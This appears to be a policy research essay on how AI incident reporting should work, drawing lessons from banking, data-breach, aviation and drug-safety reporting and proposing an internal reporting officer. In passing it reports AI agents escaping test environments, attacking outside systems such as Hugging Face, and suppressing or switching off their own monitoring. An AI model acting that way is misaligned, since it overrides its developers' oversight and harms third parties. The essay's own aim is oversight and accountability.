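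An unread report therefore keeps some of its value only if someone later has a reason to search for it and preventing the harm doesn't require immediate action. Keeping reports also intrudes on privacy, because these databases contain information on a great many people who did nothing wrong. Each new agency with access adds to the intrusion.

### Who reads reports on AI incidents?

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports on frontier AI from developers and the public through an online portal run from its cybersecurity centre. The law requires it to review developers' reports but does not require it to review the public's. If it is short of staff, it can lawfully leave unread a report from a researcher who has noticed an incident that a developer kept quiet about.

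Cal OES's page on the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not show how many reports the office has received, how many people read them, or what those people know about AI. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, may include the number of reports.

There are a few signs of expertise at the office. Michael Chen, one of the researchers behind a detailed study of how California should carry out SB 53, has since joined it. The study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives some idea of the competition a state office faces for such people.

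New York and Illinois offer less evidence because their laws are not yet in force. New York's Department of Financial Services knows how to supervise banks but will have to learn about frontier models, and neither of the two Illinois recipients is an obvious employer of machine-learning specialists. The European AI Office has the advantage of working on AI all the time, but it must also enforce the rest of the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

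From January, a single serious incident could require reports to California, New York, two agencies in Illinois and the AI Office. Each recipient would need someone who can understand the report. The AI Office will also receive the most paperwork. A developer that has signed the EU code and takes twelve weeks to resolve an incident will have to send the office a first report, about three updates and a final report.

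Illinois will charge developers to help fund the work. Britain already charges regulated firms an economic crime levy based on their revenue. In 2024–25 a firm with more than £1 billion in revenue owed £250,000 and one with between £36 million and £1 billion owed £36,000, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Levy Annual Report 2024-25*. The levy has paid for nearly 400 extra investigators, analysts and other specialists across British law enforcement, The Paypers reports. But it raised less than the government expected, so the government cut the sums it had allocated. An AI office that depended entirely on a levy would face the same risk.

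A charge on AI developers should depend on a company's size, not on how often it reports. A fee per report, which Takáts proposed for banks, would give developers another reason not to report.

For now, these offices can probably handle the number of reports, because the laws have narrow triggers and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Understanding each report is harder. Even METR and Redwood, which specialise in AI safety, needed until late August to publish their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An emergency office that received the same logs would need staff who could do comparable work, or the money to hire them.

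### If the reports multiplied

Software security offers a recent example of what happens when AI makes problems much easier to find. The French technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The people who fix software now have far more reports to handle, but attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded vulnerabilities.

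Fixes for software flaws found by AI have not kept up with the reports. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's critical review of the public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws found by its models. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed, though some of the others may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger, and some were probably recent. A model can search for flaws continuously, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

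AI incident reports could grow in number in the same way if a law required developers to report suspicions, and they would be harder to check than reports of software flaws. A software maintainer can often confirm a reported flaw by running a short program, but an official who reads that an agent may have hidden its activity usually cannot repeat what the agent did.

As a rough calculation, suppose five developers each monitor a million agent sessions a day, and their software flags one session in 10,000. That makes 100 alerts a day at each company and 182,500 a year across all five. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, American banks filed about one report for every 25 alerts. If designated officers at the five developers filtered alerts as strictly, the authority would receive 7,300 reports a year. At the Swiss rate of 370 reports per staff member, it would need about 20 people.

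If the software sent every flag straight to the authority, the authority would need about 490 people at the same rate, nearly twice FinCEN's entire staff. That number depends heavily on the monitor's settings. If the monitor flagged one session in 1,000, the authority would need about 200 people with the officers' filtering and about 4,900 without it. The inputs are invented, and a real monitor could flag far more or far less, but under any of these assumptions the officers' filtering reduces the authority's work to a twenty-fifth. A law that required automatic forwarding would lose that reduction and repeat Germany's mistake of sending everything to a new unit at once.

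The authority could use language models to sort the reports, as FIUs are starting to do. But the most capable models come from the companies that file the reports, and it would be unwise to use a developer's model to screen reports of incidents involving that same model. The authority could instead run the reports through models from two or more companies and have a person read any report the models disagreed on, along with a random sample of those they all ranked low.

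## Does it matter whether a company reports on a customer or on itself?

When a bank reports the café owner's £40,000, the police may question him or a court may freeze his money, while the bank loses little more than a compliance officer's time. OpenAI faced the consequences itself when it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within a fortnight, 15 state attorneys general had told it to preserve everything it held on the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California sued the company in November.

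The contrast has exceptions. A bank that reports late also reveals that its own controls are slow, as J.P. Morgan's German subsidiary did. An AI developer that reports a user who seems to be planning a crime is in much the same position as a bank. But most incidents that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover are failures of the developer's own model or security.

### Adding the cost of exposure

In Takáts's model, filing a report takes effort but does not otherwise harm the bank. Takáts did not consider a company that reports on itself, but his formulas can be extended to that case by adding the harm the company suffers from a report to the filing cost.

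In the earlier example, a bank examined 100,000 transfers, of which 1% were laundering. Its signals were 90% precise, examining a transfer cost 2 and filing a report cost 1. Suppose an AI developer examines 100,000 unusual events with the same percentages and costs, but each report also costs it 50 in lawyers' fees, official questions and bad publicity. The 50 is an invented figure, chosen to be much larger than the filing cost.

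Examining every event and reporting the 10,800 with high signals now costs the developer 200,000 plus 10,800 × 51, or 750,800. This avoids fines on the 900 real incidents among them, so it is worthwhile only if the expected fine for each missed incident is at least 834, compared with 234 for the bank. Reporting the other 89,200 events as well would cost another 4,549,200 and avoid fines on the remaining 100 incidents, so the developer will report everything only if the expected fine exceeds about 45,500, compared with 892 for the bank.

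| Expected fine for a missed case | Bank reporting on customers | Developer reporting on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Doesn't look | Doesn't look |
| 500 | Reports high signals | Doesn't look |
| 1,000 | Reports everything | Reports high signals |
| 50,000 | Reports everything | Reports everything |

A fine of 500 makes the bank report carefully, but the developer would rather not look for incidents. Over-reporting is the main worry about banks, but the developer does it only if the fine is enormous.

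A developer may monitor its models anyway because it wants products that work. If this monitoring adds no cost, the developer only has to decide whether to report what it has already seen. A bank in that position would report a high signal once the expected fine exceeded 12, but the developer would not report one until the expected fine exceeded 612.

These figures assume that reporting a false alarm hurts the developer as much as reporting a real incident. If the developer instead loses 50 for each real incident it reports and nothing for a false alarm, the lowest fine that works drops from 834 to 284, and the fine that produces blanket reporting drops to 942. The change is so large because 11 of every 12 reports in the example are false alarms, so they caused most of the harm from exposure. A legislature may be unable to protect a company from the harm of admitting a real failure, but it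 could help a lot by making honest false alarms harmless, for instance by keeping them confidential.

California's penalty looks weak by this standard. If the state had a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the maximum penalty of $1 million would have an expected value of $100,000. One investigation by the attorney general could cost a developer more than that in legal fees.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to be honest. Engineers may refuse to stay quiet, and a company that hides an incident may pay far more if somebody finds out than it would have paid for the incident itself. Other industries that report on themselves provide some evidence about whether such pressures are strong enough.

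### Europe's data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires a company that loses control of personal data to tell its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. The company does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

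Many companies reported too much about themselves, although one might expect them to report too little. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, said its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to his staff, that they didn't need to report anything. He said some were over-reporting because they wanted to be transparent or thought the law required them to report everything.

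The prediction can fail, and the regulator's figures suggest why. In its review of the first year, the office reported receiving about 14,000 breach reports and closing more than 12,000. Only about 17.5% of the closed cases required the organisation to do anything, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. Many breaches are also minor, such as a letter sent to the wrong address. For a typical company, reporting a breach probably had almost no consequences, while the new maximum fine was frightening. Under those conditions, the model would predict over-reporting too.

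Reporting rates also varied widely between countries. By January 2019, the Netherlands had received about 15,400 breach notifications and Britain about 10,600, according to a count by the law firm DLA Piper, although Britain has roughly four times as many people. Dutch companies had been reporting breaches under a national law since 2016, which may have made reporting seem routine. Some British companies were probably missing breaches or not reporting them, while others reported trivial ones.

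Companies are more tempted to hide large breaches. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while American regulators were already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. A new chief executive made the breach public a year later. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the American states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received probation.

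Uber's breach happened under American law, so it doesn't test the European rule. But Uber had strong reasons to keep quiet, unlike a company that has sent a letter to the wrong person, and a serious AI incident would usually be more like Uber's case.

Under Germany's data protection act, the authorities may use a company's breach notification against it in proceedings over a fine only if the company agrees. They can still punish the company for the breach using evidence they obtain elsewhere. This removes a company's fear that its notification will be used as evidence against it, but not its fear that the notification will lead the authorities to other evidence.

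### What pilots get for reporting

American aviation goes further by offering people something in return for a report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

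The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove everything that could identify the reporter. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and put reports in a public database.

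The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. And if the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
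- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules, but the report can protect the pilot from a penalty. A pilot who has wandered into restricted airspace therefore has good reason to report it that evening. In the model, this makes the cost of exposure negative.

NASA's system gives this protection to individuals, not companies, so it is a better guide to protecting an AI engineer who made a mistake than to protecting her employer. Under a separate programme for airlines, the FAA generally doesn't fine an airline that discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause.

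A programme that forgives self-reported violations needs somebody to check that the company has stopped committing them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline let it keep flying them for several more days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

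NASA's 100,000 reports show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they feel safe doing so. It is unclear how much of the improvement in air safety came from the reports, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't measure how often a given problem occurs.

### What drug companies must report

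EU law requires drug companies to report on their own products. They must report every serious suspected side effect to the European drug-safety database within 15 days of learning of it, and every non-serious one within 90 days, even if they do not believe the drug caused the problem. A report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

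Each company must also have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance (drug safety) permanently available. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for the system that collects and assesses side effects. Under official guidance, the company should give this person enough authority to influence that system and arrange a deputy for absences. This is probably the closest existing job to that of an officer who reports an AI developer's own failures, since a bank's designated officer reports mostly on customers.

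Drug companies file these self-reports despite the risk of exposure, partly because no single report is very embarrassing. Every widely used medicine produces thousands of suspected reactions, many of which would have happened without it. Under American rules, filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the effect. A company also knows that doctors and patients can report directly to the regulator, so its silence may look odd. Inspectors examine its whole safety system, whether or not they suspect a particular failure.

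In the most notable lapse on record, Roche, a Swiss drug company, had not properly evaluated about 80,000 reports collected through an American patient support programme, the European Medicines Agency said in 2012. The reports included 15,161 of deaths. The agency did not know whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths, since many of the patients were seriously ill. British inspectors found the reports during a routine check of Roche's system, which was not prompted by anything suspicious in the company's filings.

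AI developers could also benefit from filing many reports. If each company reported a hundred near misses a year, one more would hardly be news. At present, reports are so rare that journalists and prosecutors would treat one as a confession. A legislature can start to make reporting routine by requiring reports of minor incidents, but the first companies to file will still get more attention than later ones.

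### Should reports lead to penalties?

India's AI governance guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, propose a national database of AI incidents to which people can report without fear of penalties. An official committee had already argued that the database should not begin as an enforcement tool. The guidelines are voluntary, so a company can lawfully choose not to report.

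India's older cybersecurity rules, by contrast, require companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours, and carry criminal penalties. A developer there could tell the database that its agent had misbehaved without facing a penalty, but face a serious one for failing to tell the cybersecurity agency about an attack on the same agent.

By contrast, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the governor's expert working group, recommended reporting harmful events that occur once AI systems are in use. It suggested that existing regulators could act on the risks these reports uncovered. The disadvantage is that a company's lawyers will also read each report carefully.

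I expect a database without penalties to collect more reports of near misses, and a regulator with legal powers to be more useful once someone has been hurt. Aviation has both kinds of system. NASA collects reports of near misses, and federal investigators handle accidents.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 that no American law clearly required them to disclose. KQED reported that OpenAI said on 20 July it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack the next day. Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had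 too. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own test runs.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework that sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will decide and what each report will contain. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean models behaving in ways their developer did not intend. It also published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The company introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally as well, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

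The calculation predicts that companies will stay silent when penalties are low. These companies may have disclosed incidents anyway because many of the incidents had an outside victim who could reveal them. According to California's lawyers, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI could choose how to announce the incident, but it probably couldn't have kept it secret for long.

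A disclosure also does a company less harm once rivals have made similar ones. After OpenAI's announcement, readers could take Anthropic's as evidence of a problem across the industry. And a company that expects more incidents may want to explain them itself before a journalist does.

Incidents that no victim is likely to publicise are a better test of a company's candour, and the record on those is weaker. Mission Local describes a Reuters story linking OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

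If those figures are right, the public learned of about a third of the incidents. The others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them, and the two totals may not count the same things. But even trivial incidents could matter together, and an authority might learn more from eighty small losses of control at one company than from one large one. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that criticised the lack of any mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

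### California sues

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not accuse them of breaking SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

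Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every person OpenAI's statements misled. The profits could be worth more than either total.

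People who worry about candour can point to the complaint's use of OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites both. The complaint's opening pages also include the admission of more than 80 losses of control.

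A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such research, especially if the companies that publish most also get sued most. OpenAI told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, paid for an independent one and told the affected organisations.

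The opposite view is that the suit punishes concealment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew of. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) argues that if this is true, it is hard to believe OpenAI made its public statements about transparency in good faith. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has decided who is right.

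On this view, voluntary disclosure without enforcement lets a company publish the incidents that make it look responsible and withhold the rest. A lawsuit raises the expected cost of hiding incidents, which is the incentive a developer needs according to the calculation. A promise not to act on anything a company discloses would also protect the company partly at the expense of Hugging Face and the owners of other systems that agents attacked.

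Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different kinds of disclosure. Developers will go on announcing attacks that have an outside victim, because the news will get out anyway and concealment now looks riskier. They may publish less about failures that nobody outside has noticed, such as agents that switched off their own monitoring in a company's internal systems. Those are the near misses that other developers most need to hear about, and authorities can't easily discover them. This is a guess, because the suit is less than three weeks old. Counting the disclosures of each kind that OpenAI and its rivals publish over the next year would be a reasonable test.

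A court or legislature could separate the two effects by treating disclosures differently from the conduct they describe, as German law does with data breaches. California could still have sued over the attack on Hugging Face using Hugging Face's records, and over misleading safety claims using the claims themselves, without using the research in which OpenAI volunteered a weakness. The other suits against OpenAI would affect openness in different ways. Vinyas lists cases from Florida, Texas and a group of eight states that sued on 14 October, and says the states want remedies ranging from compulsory incident disclosure to halting development of new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

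### When the developer suspects a user

When a developer reports on a user, it exposes somebody other than itself, so over-reporting becomes a concern again. US federal law has long required online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. Since 2024, a large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence, but there is no fine for reporting too much.

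The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new way of combining reports about the same viral content, and some of it may reflect the spread of encrypted messaging. Even the lower figure is more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports that American financial institutions file each year.

Many of the reports are of little use to police. Germany's federal police received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 52% of them relevant under German criminal law. In a 2024 study of the CyberTipline, Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues at Stanford found that officers struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger, because serious and trivial reports can look alike. Companies often left out useful information. If a company did not tick the box saying whether an employee had looked at a file,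 American police might need a warrant to open it, which could delay them by days.

NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent the vast majority after scanning data it had collected to train its models. These reports satisfied Amazon's duty to report, but police could not use them. NCMEC said it could not act on them because Amazon had not said where the material came from. Amazon replied that it did not have those details and had deliberately set its scanning to catch too much.

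The CyberTipline also shows that a duty to report does not make companies look for abuse. The law requires them to report what they know about, but expressly does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Meta's services made about 30 million reports, Google made about 1.5 million, and Apple made 267. Apple had little to report because it had chosen to look at much less, and had dropped a plan to scan photos in its cloud storage. Privacy is a good argument for that choice, but the totals reflect how much each company scans more than what its users do.

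False reports hurt people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. The New York Times reported the following year that police had investigated and cleared him, but that Google would not restore his account. The café owner might have lost his bank account in much the same way.

AI developers already take part in this system. OpenAI made 947 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The number of users had grown and more of them could upload images, so the increase does not necessarily mean a larger share of them were committing crimes. Police can usually establish whether an image is illegal, but it is much harder to decide whether a conversation means that someone will commit violence.

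### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

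Under British banking law, the employees' worries would almost certainly have been enough for a report. The test is whether a possibility is "more than fanciful", and a possibility of violence that a dozen people thought worth debating surely passes it. OpenAI applied a far stricter test, and no law required it to use a different one.

There were reasons for the stricter test. American law generally bars the services it covers from volunteering the contents of users' messages to the police, but makes an exception when the service believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and the matter cannot wait. A company used to that rule will naturally look for an emergency before reporting. People also write to chatbots about violence because they are working on a novel, angry with a relative or frightened by their own thoughts. If one user in 100,000 raised a genuine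 suspicion each week, a service with a billion weekly users would send police 10,000 reports a week. Armed officers might visit people who had threatened nobody, and others in distress might stop asking for help.

To judge fairly, without hindsight, whether OpenAI should have reported this user before the massacre, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and belonged to people who hurt no one. OpenAI has not published that number. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report either, although they had dealt with the attacker before.

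OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, it said it would no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it referred an account to police. It also set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and said it would have reported the account in this case under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

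The new policy lowers the threshold, but OpenAI still sets it and can change it again. The company is also now under pressure to report more, much as a bank's compliance officer is. It faces several lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to violent crimes, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It would be blamed far more for failing to report an attacker than for reporting someone who posed no threat.

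A report on a user can also implicate the developer. If the chatbot encouraged the user or helped to plan an attack, the conversation that would alert the police is also evidence against the company. Transfer records can likewise be evidence against a bank that ignored obvious laundering, but a chatbot may have discussed the user's plans with him for weeks, which a bank does not do.

Closing the account had its own drawback, because it alerted a dangerous user without alerting the police, who could have visited the house. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

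## What would a designated reporting officer in an AI company do?

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, but none of them was legally answerable for the decision. At a British bank, the designated officer would have had to decide. No leading AI developer is known to have anyone with exactly that job, though several have staff who do parts of it.

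### Who handles safety reports now

Anthropic comes closest to having a designated reporting officer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2023) published the first version in September of that year and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. A member of staff called the responsible scaling officer oversees how the company carries out the policy. The officer makes sure the work has enough resources, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports from staff who think the company may have broken the policy.

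Staff can report anonymously, and can take a report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including any it could not substantiate. A revised procedure, which Anthropic made public in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

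This officer handles only complaints that Anthropic has broken its own policy. An agent could break into another company's server without anyone at Anthropic breaking the policy, so an engineer who noticed the break-in might have no reason to use the procedure. If a complaint is well founded and involves a serious safety risk, the company must tell its board and "may provide public notice". The procedure does not mention telling an authority.

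OpenAI spreads the work across several teams. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, lists the ways the company may learn of an incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams investigate, and the company then analyses whether any law requires a report. The framework does not name the person who decides this. It gives responsibility for SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC and for the EU code to an Irish subsidiary whose board oversees the risks.

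At OpenAI, a separate group of senior safety staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This arrangement may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

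In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI includes a category for AI safety concerns and asks staff who are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct to "tell us anyway", much as banks ask clerks to report when in doubt. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. But AIWI also claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

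Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the company's plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. If such a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not addressed, the company "aims" to inform governments, which is weaker than a duty to inform them. Staff can also use Google's general ethics helpline.

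SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, but only for "covered employees", which the text in AGORA defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds delivery software with an agent probably isn't one, even if she is the first to see the agent misbehave. The company must share reports from the channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any whom the reporting employee has accused.

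The EU code has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for risk. METR (2025) has published a template for companies that follow it, with separate sections on responsibility for risk and readiness for serious incidents. Under the code, a company assigns four tasks: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and checking independently that all of this works. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks, and the head of internal audit might do the independent check. None of the four tasks is to decide whether to report an incident.

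None of these people has a personal legal duty to report an incident outside the company. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place the duty to report on the developer, which can choose who carries it out.

A developer could give a reporting officer some legal backing without a new statute. METR explains that the commitments in a company's SB 53 framework are legally binding, so a company that promised in its framework to have a reporting officer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise. Anthropic's officer has a weaker legal basis because the role comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and keeps separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

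### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would cover an attack that nearly succeeded. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

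The proposal would suit OpenAI in some ways. The company told California that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one chief executive's view that OpenAI may be better able to bear these than smaller rivals. That is a reason to look closely at how a law would treat small developers, but a weak argument against monitoring models that can break into other companies.

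Carnegie's November study of SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, starts from the idea that the state should trust companies to manage risks, since they have most of the expertise, and then verify their claims. Its summary calls on California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and protocols for shutting models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's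 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The shutdown proposal has been debated before. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and SB 53 left it out.

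The accounts of OpenAI's request, the summary of the Carnegie study and the governor's announcement do not specify who inside the company should be responsible for reporting. Jonas Schuett comes closer in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), which applies a model used by banks and other large firms. Product and research teams manage the risks of their own work, a risk or compliance function advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In a later paper, Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal auditors, who could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. But these auditors would report problems to the board, which could still withhold the information from the state.

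### The officer's job, part by part

Receiving reports is the easiest part of a bank officer's job to copy. A British clerk who tells the officer about a suspicion has met her legal duty, and engineers would benefit from an equally simple rule. The AI officer should hear from more people than SB 53's channel covers, including contractors, engineers with no formal responsibility for risk, and outsiders. OpenAI says it learned from an outside company, Hugging Face, that it had lost control of its agents.

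AI companies should not copy the British penalty for clerks who fail to report suspicions. AI agents often behave oddly, and engineers who could go to prison for ignoring it would report every instance they saw.

The test for reporting needs the most change. A bank officer asks whether someone may be laundering money, which is a crime with a legal definition. "Suspicious behaviour by a model" has no such definition and could include many of an agent's ordinary errors. A workable law could combine the bank's low standard of certainty with a short list of reportable events. An AI company's officer would have to report if she saw a more than fanciful possibility that a model had, for example, entered an outside system without permission, disabled its monitoring or copied its own weights, even if nobody was harmed.

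This would spare the officer from estimating the risk of a catastrophe, which SB 53 requires of developers when a model deceives them. But a list leaves out failures nobody has thought of yet, so someone would have to keep updating it. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review some of its definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". That review should also cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which it currently leaves out.

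British law sets no fixed deadline for reporting a suspicion, but an AI officer needs one because her employer has reasons to delay. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow should be enough for a short first report that states what the company does not know, with a fuller one to follow, as under the EU code. The deadline should run from when the officer or her deputy receives the internal report, so that the company's lawyers could not gain time by arguing about whether it had "discovered" an incident.

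When a reporting officer at an AI company decides not to report a suspicion, she should have to write down why, because that decision also spares her employer embarrassment. American banks don't have to do this. The officer would record what she heard, what she checked, why she dismissed the suspicion and where to find the logs. Anthropic already does something similar by documenting complaints and telling its board about them, including those it rejects.

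Someone outside the company should read some of these records. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has recently passed laws to set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems. An auditor could pick 50 refusals at random each year and check whether a sensible officer could have made the same decision on the same facts. The records would also protect an officer who had reasonably dismissed a suspicion that later proved right.

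The hardest part to apply to AI companies is the pause while an authority responds. British authorities have seven working days to refuse consent, which would be too short for most AI incidents, since METR and Redwood spent weeks on the Hugging Face attack. If silence counted as consent, as it does for a bank, a developer could restart a dangerous system and truthfully say that the state had not objected.

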